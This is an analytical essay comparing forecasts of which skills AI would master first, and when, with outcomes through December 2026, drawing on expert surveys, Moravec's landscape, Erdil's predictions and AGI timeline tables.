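One bad forecast can cause much of the error in a predicted order. Leaving out the bestseller and the Putnam competition, the five tasks in the table with the clearest outcomes form ten pairs. Respondents to the 2016 survey ordered six of those pairs correctly, when guessing would get five right on average. All four errors involve laundry. The other four tasks are in the right order, although the race and the theorems arrived within a year of each other and respondents had expected them about 32 years apart. Five tasks are too few to prove anything, but they suggest that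 the respondents' main mistake about the order was underestimating how hard manual work is for machines.

Respondents to the 2023 survey expected a robot to be able to install the wiring in a new house before AI could routinely prove publishable theorems. By 2026, AI had solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics, and no robot was close to wiring a house by itself.

### How wording changes the dates

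The surveys' dates depend heavily on how the question is worded. Grace's team asked half the respondents for the year in which the chance of success would reach a given percentage, and the other half for the chance of success by a given year. Consistent people would give the same forecast either way, but in 2023 the answers to one question put machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people 17 years away, and the answers to the other put them 34 years away.

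Another change of wording makes an even larger difference. The 2023 respondents gave machines a 50 percent chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047, but a 50 percent chance of being able to take over every occupation only by 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so the two dates should be close together. Grace and colleagues don't know why they aren't. The question about occupations came after questions about particular jobs, which may have made people think of harder cases. Respondents also put the automation of surgeons later than 2047, even though surgery is one of the tasks.

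The analysis adds its own uncertainty. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) points out that producing a single curve takes several judgment calls about how to fit a curve to each person's answers and how to combine those curves.

These problems should affect the predicted dates more than the predicted order. Asking researchers for probabilities by fixed years made their predictions systematically later, but if the dates for all tasks move back together, the ranking stays the same. The surveys got parts of the ranking wrong because researchers shared the common intuition that folding a shirt is easy.

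### Erdil's list after two years

In December 2024 Erdil forecast that machines would reach mathematics and other research, software, digital art and parts of management before the work of mechanics, plumbers and surgeons.

Machines got even better at mathematics than he suggested. He saw a shortage of good data as the only obstacle and thought companies could get around it by paying people to write examples or having machines generate them. Progress in software roughly matched his expectations. By 2026, Claude was writing most of Anthropic's code, although people still decided what to build.

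Art is harder to score, partly because machines were already good at some of it. In a test that Alexander ran shortly before Erdil's essay, about 11,000 people tried to tell AI pictures from human ones, and the typical participant was right only 60 percent of the time. Erdil also included novels, and nobody has shown that machines can match good novelists over a whole book.

Management is the weakest item in these forecasts. Erdil expected data on management to be especially scarce and thought AI would make managers more productive rather than replace them. By late 2026, machines were still noticeably worse at tasks that require judgment than at coding, and there was little direct evidence of how well they manage anything large.

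As Erdil expected, machines had not overtaken people in any of the three manual trades by December 2026. Two years is a short time, though, and machines may master the three at different times. In 2025 a robot at Johns Hopkins University performed the clipping and cutting stages of gallbladder removal on eight pig gallbladders without human help, though more slowly than a surgeon. The organs were outside the body, which makes the job much easier. But operating rooms are more standardized than basements, and surgical robots already record what surgeons do with them. Machines could therefore master surgery before plumbing, even though surgery takes people far longer to learn.

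Erdil had the advantage of writing when language models were already good at programming and competition mathematics. The more than two thousand experts polled in October 2023 had some of that evidence too, but they still expected machines to wire houses before proving theorems. Erdil's theory was more accurate than the poll on the one comparison that both forecasts clearly made, between abstract reasoning and manual work.

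### Order against dates

In a 2017 article for *Science*, Erik Brynjolfsson and Tom Mitchell listed the features that make a task suitable for machine learning, including large sets of digital examples, clear feedback, and no need for dexterity or long chains of reasoning. Schaal describes a 2018 study that applied similar criteria to the tasks in O*NET and found few occupations that machine learning could automate completely.

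| Forecast | Made in | Predicted order | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec's robots | 1993 | handling objects, learning, mental rehearsal, reasoning | wrong: reasoning came before general skill with objects |
| Moravec's landscape | 1997 | arithmetic; chess and proof; movement, handling and social skills | mostly right, except that typed conversation came before research mathematics |
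| Frey and Osborne | 2013 | office work and driving; manual repair; creative and social work | right about office work, wrong about the last two stages |
| Grace and colleagues | 2016 | laundry, simple code, essays, running, mathematical research | right apart from laundry |
| Brynjolfsson and Mitchell | 2017 | tasks with data and feedback before those needing dexterity or long reasoning | right, except about long reasoning |
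| Grace and colleagues | 2023 | house wiring before mathematical research | wrong |
| Erdil | 2024 | mathematics, software, art and some management before manual trades | right about mathematics and software, undecided on management |

Forecasters who started from a theory of what makes a skill hard have predicted the order better than the dates. Moravec got most of the order right with his landscape but was almost thirty years out on theorem proving. Erdil predicted an order but gave no dates. For a time, surveys were better on dates than on order. Researchers surveyed in 2016 were good at predicting dates for tasks a few years away but poor at seeing which kinds of task would take longer than they sounded.

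AI advanced in mathematics sooner than almost everyone predicted, including people chosen for their forecasting record. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters (people who have done unusually well in forecasting tournaments) how likely AI was to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The superforecasters gave it a 2.3 percent chance and the experts 8.6 percent (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025). AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

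A few months later, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, reported that the median expert gave AI a 60 percent chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. The Riemann hypothesis is one of these seven problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes how much the experts disagreed. A quarter of them gave a chance of about 81 percent or more, and another quarter gave about 30 percent or less. Claude helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, more than thirteen years before the deadline. This doesn't refute a 60 percent forecast, but forecasts near the top of the range were much closer to the outcome.

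A simple rule might have done as well as any of these methods: machines first learn tasks that have both plentiful examples and answers a program can check, then tasks with one of the two, and finally tasks with neither. Chess and programming have both. Ordinary prose has the examples, and mathematics has the checkable answers. Plumbing has few recorded examples, and finding out whether a repair has worked can take days. This ranking matches what happened at least as well as Moravec's, and unlike his, it allows for the early arrival of fluent chatbots.

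The rule has problems too. It doesn't settle whether prose or mathematics should come first, because each has one of the two advantages. Running looks like a late skill unless simulated practice counts as data, and people may think to count it only after seeing robots win races. The rule would also have wrongly put Angry Birds near the front, as the researchers did, because a program can play the game endlessly and see its score at once. Perhaps few laboratories cared enough to try. Anyone stating the rule today also knows which skills machines have reached, whereas Brynjolfsson and Mitchell had to make their forecasts in 2017. They were right about data, feedback and dexterity, but wrong to expect that machines would fail at long reasoning, since the proof of the Riemann hypothesis took a great deal of it.

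### Forecasts of human-level AI

Most recent forecasts give a date by which machines will be able to do nearly everything, rather than ranking skills. Definitions of "nearly everything" vary a good deal.

| Who made the forecast | What machines must do | Even odds by |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 (Grace and colleagues) | every task better and more cheaply than people | 2047 |
| AI researchers, 2023 (same survey) | every occupation better and more cheaply than people | 2116 |
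| Experts, 2026 | nearly all non-physical work, better than a 90th-percentile professional | 2050, if before 2100 |
| Superforecasters, 2026 | the same | 2047, if before 2100 |

The 2026 figures come from an April and May survey reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The report defines AGI as a commercially available system that can outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation. Operating the system must cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labor. This definition leaves out most manual work and physical skills such as running, so it covers only part of Moravec's peaks.

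The question also asked when more than half of the panel will agree that such a system exists, which might be years after it first does. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance of that agreement before 2100 and, if it does happen by then, a 50 percent chance of it by 2050, which implies a 40 percent chance overall by 2050. The experts' other answers gave a 75 percent chance before 2065 on the same condition, or 60 percent overall, so the overall chance would reach 50 percent in roughly 2057.

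Oddly, the 2026 experts gave a later date for AI that does office work (2050) than the 2023 researchers gave for AI that does everything (2047). The groups were different, and the 2026 question required the panel to agree. But both dates were 24 years away at the time, as Alexander would expect if respondents pick a number of years that sounds reasonable. Moravec's "half century" in 1997 also implied 2047, presumably by coincidence.

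Forecasts depend as much on who answers as on the definition used. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a group of volunteer forecasters, many of them early in AI careers. Half the group expected machines to beat people at every task by 2030, using nearly the same definition as the researchers who said 2047. People who already expect rapid progress may be more likely to join such a survey, and they may also know more about the subject than the average machine learning researcher.

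Some forecasters predict an earlier milestone rather than a single endpoint. The AI Futures Project uses an "Automated Coder", which *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) defines as an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The project's mid-2026 update moved its dates slightly earlier. An Automated Coder would be a step toward Tegmark's tipping point. The milestone also implies that AI will automate software before most other work, which the evidence so far supports.

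Short-range forecasts can be checked sooner. The 2026 panel also predicted how long a software task AI could complete with 80 percent reliability on METR's test by the end of the year. The median expert said 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened on April 20. On May 8, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, so most of the progress the panel expected by December had already happened.
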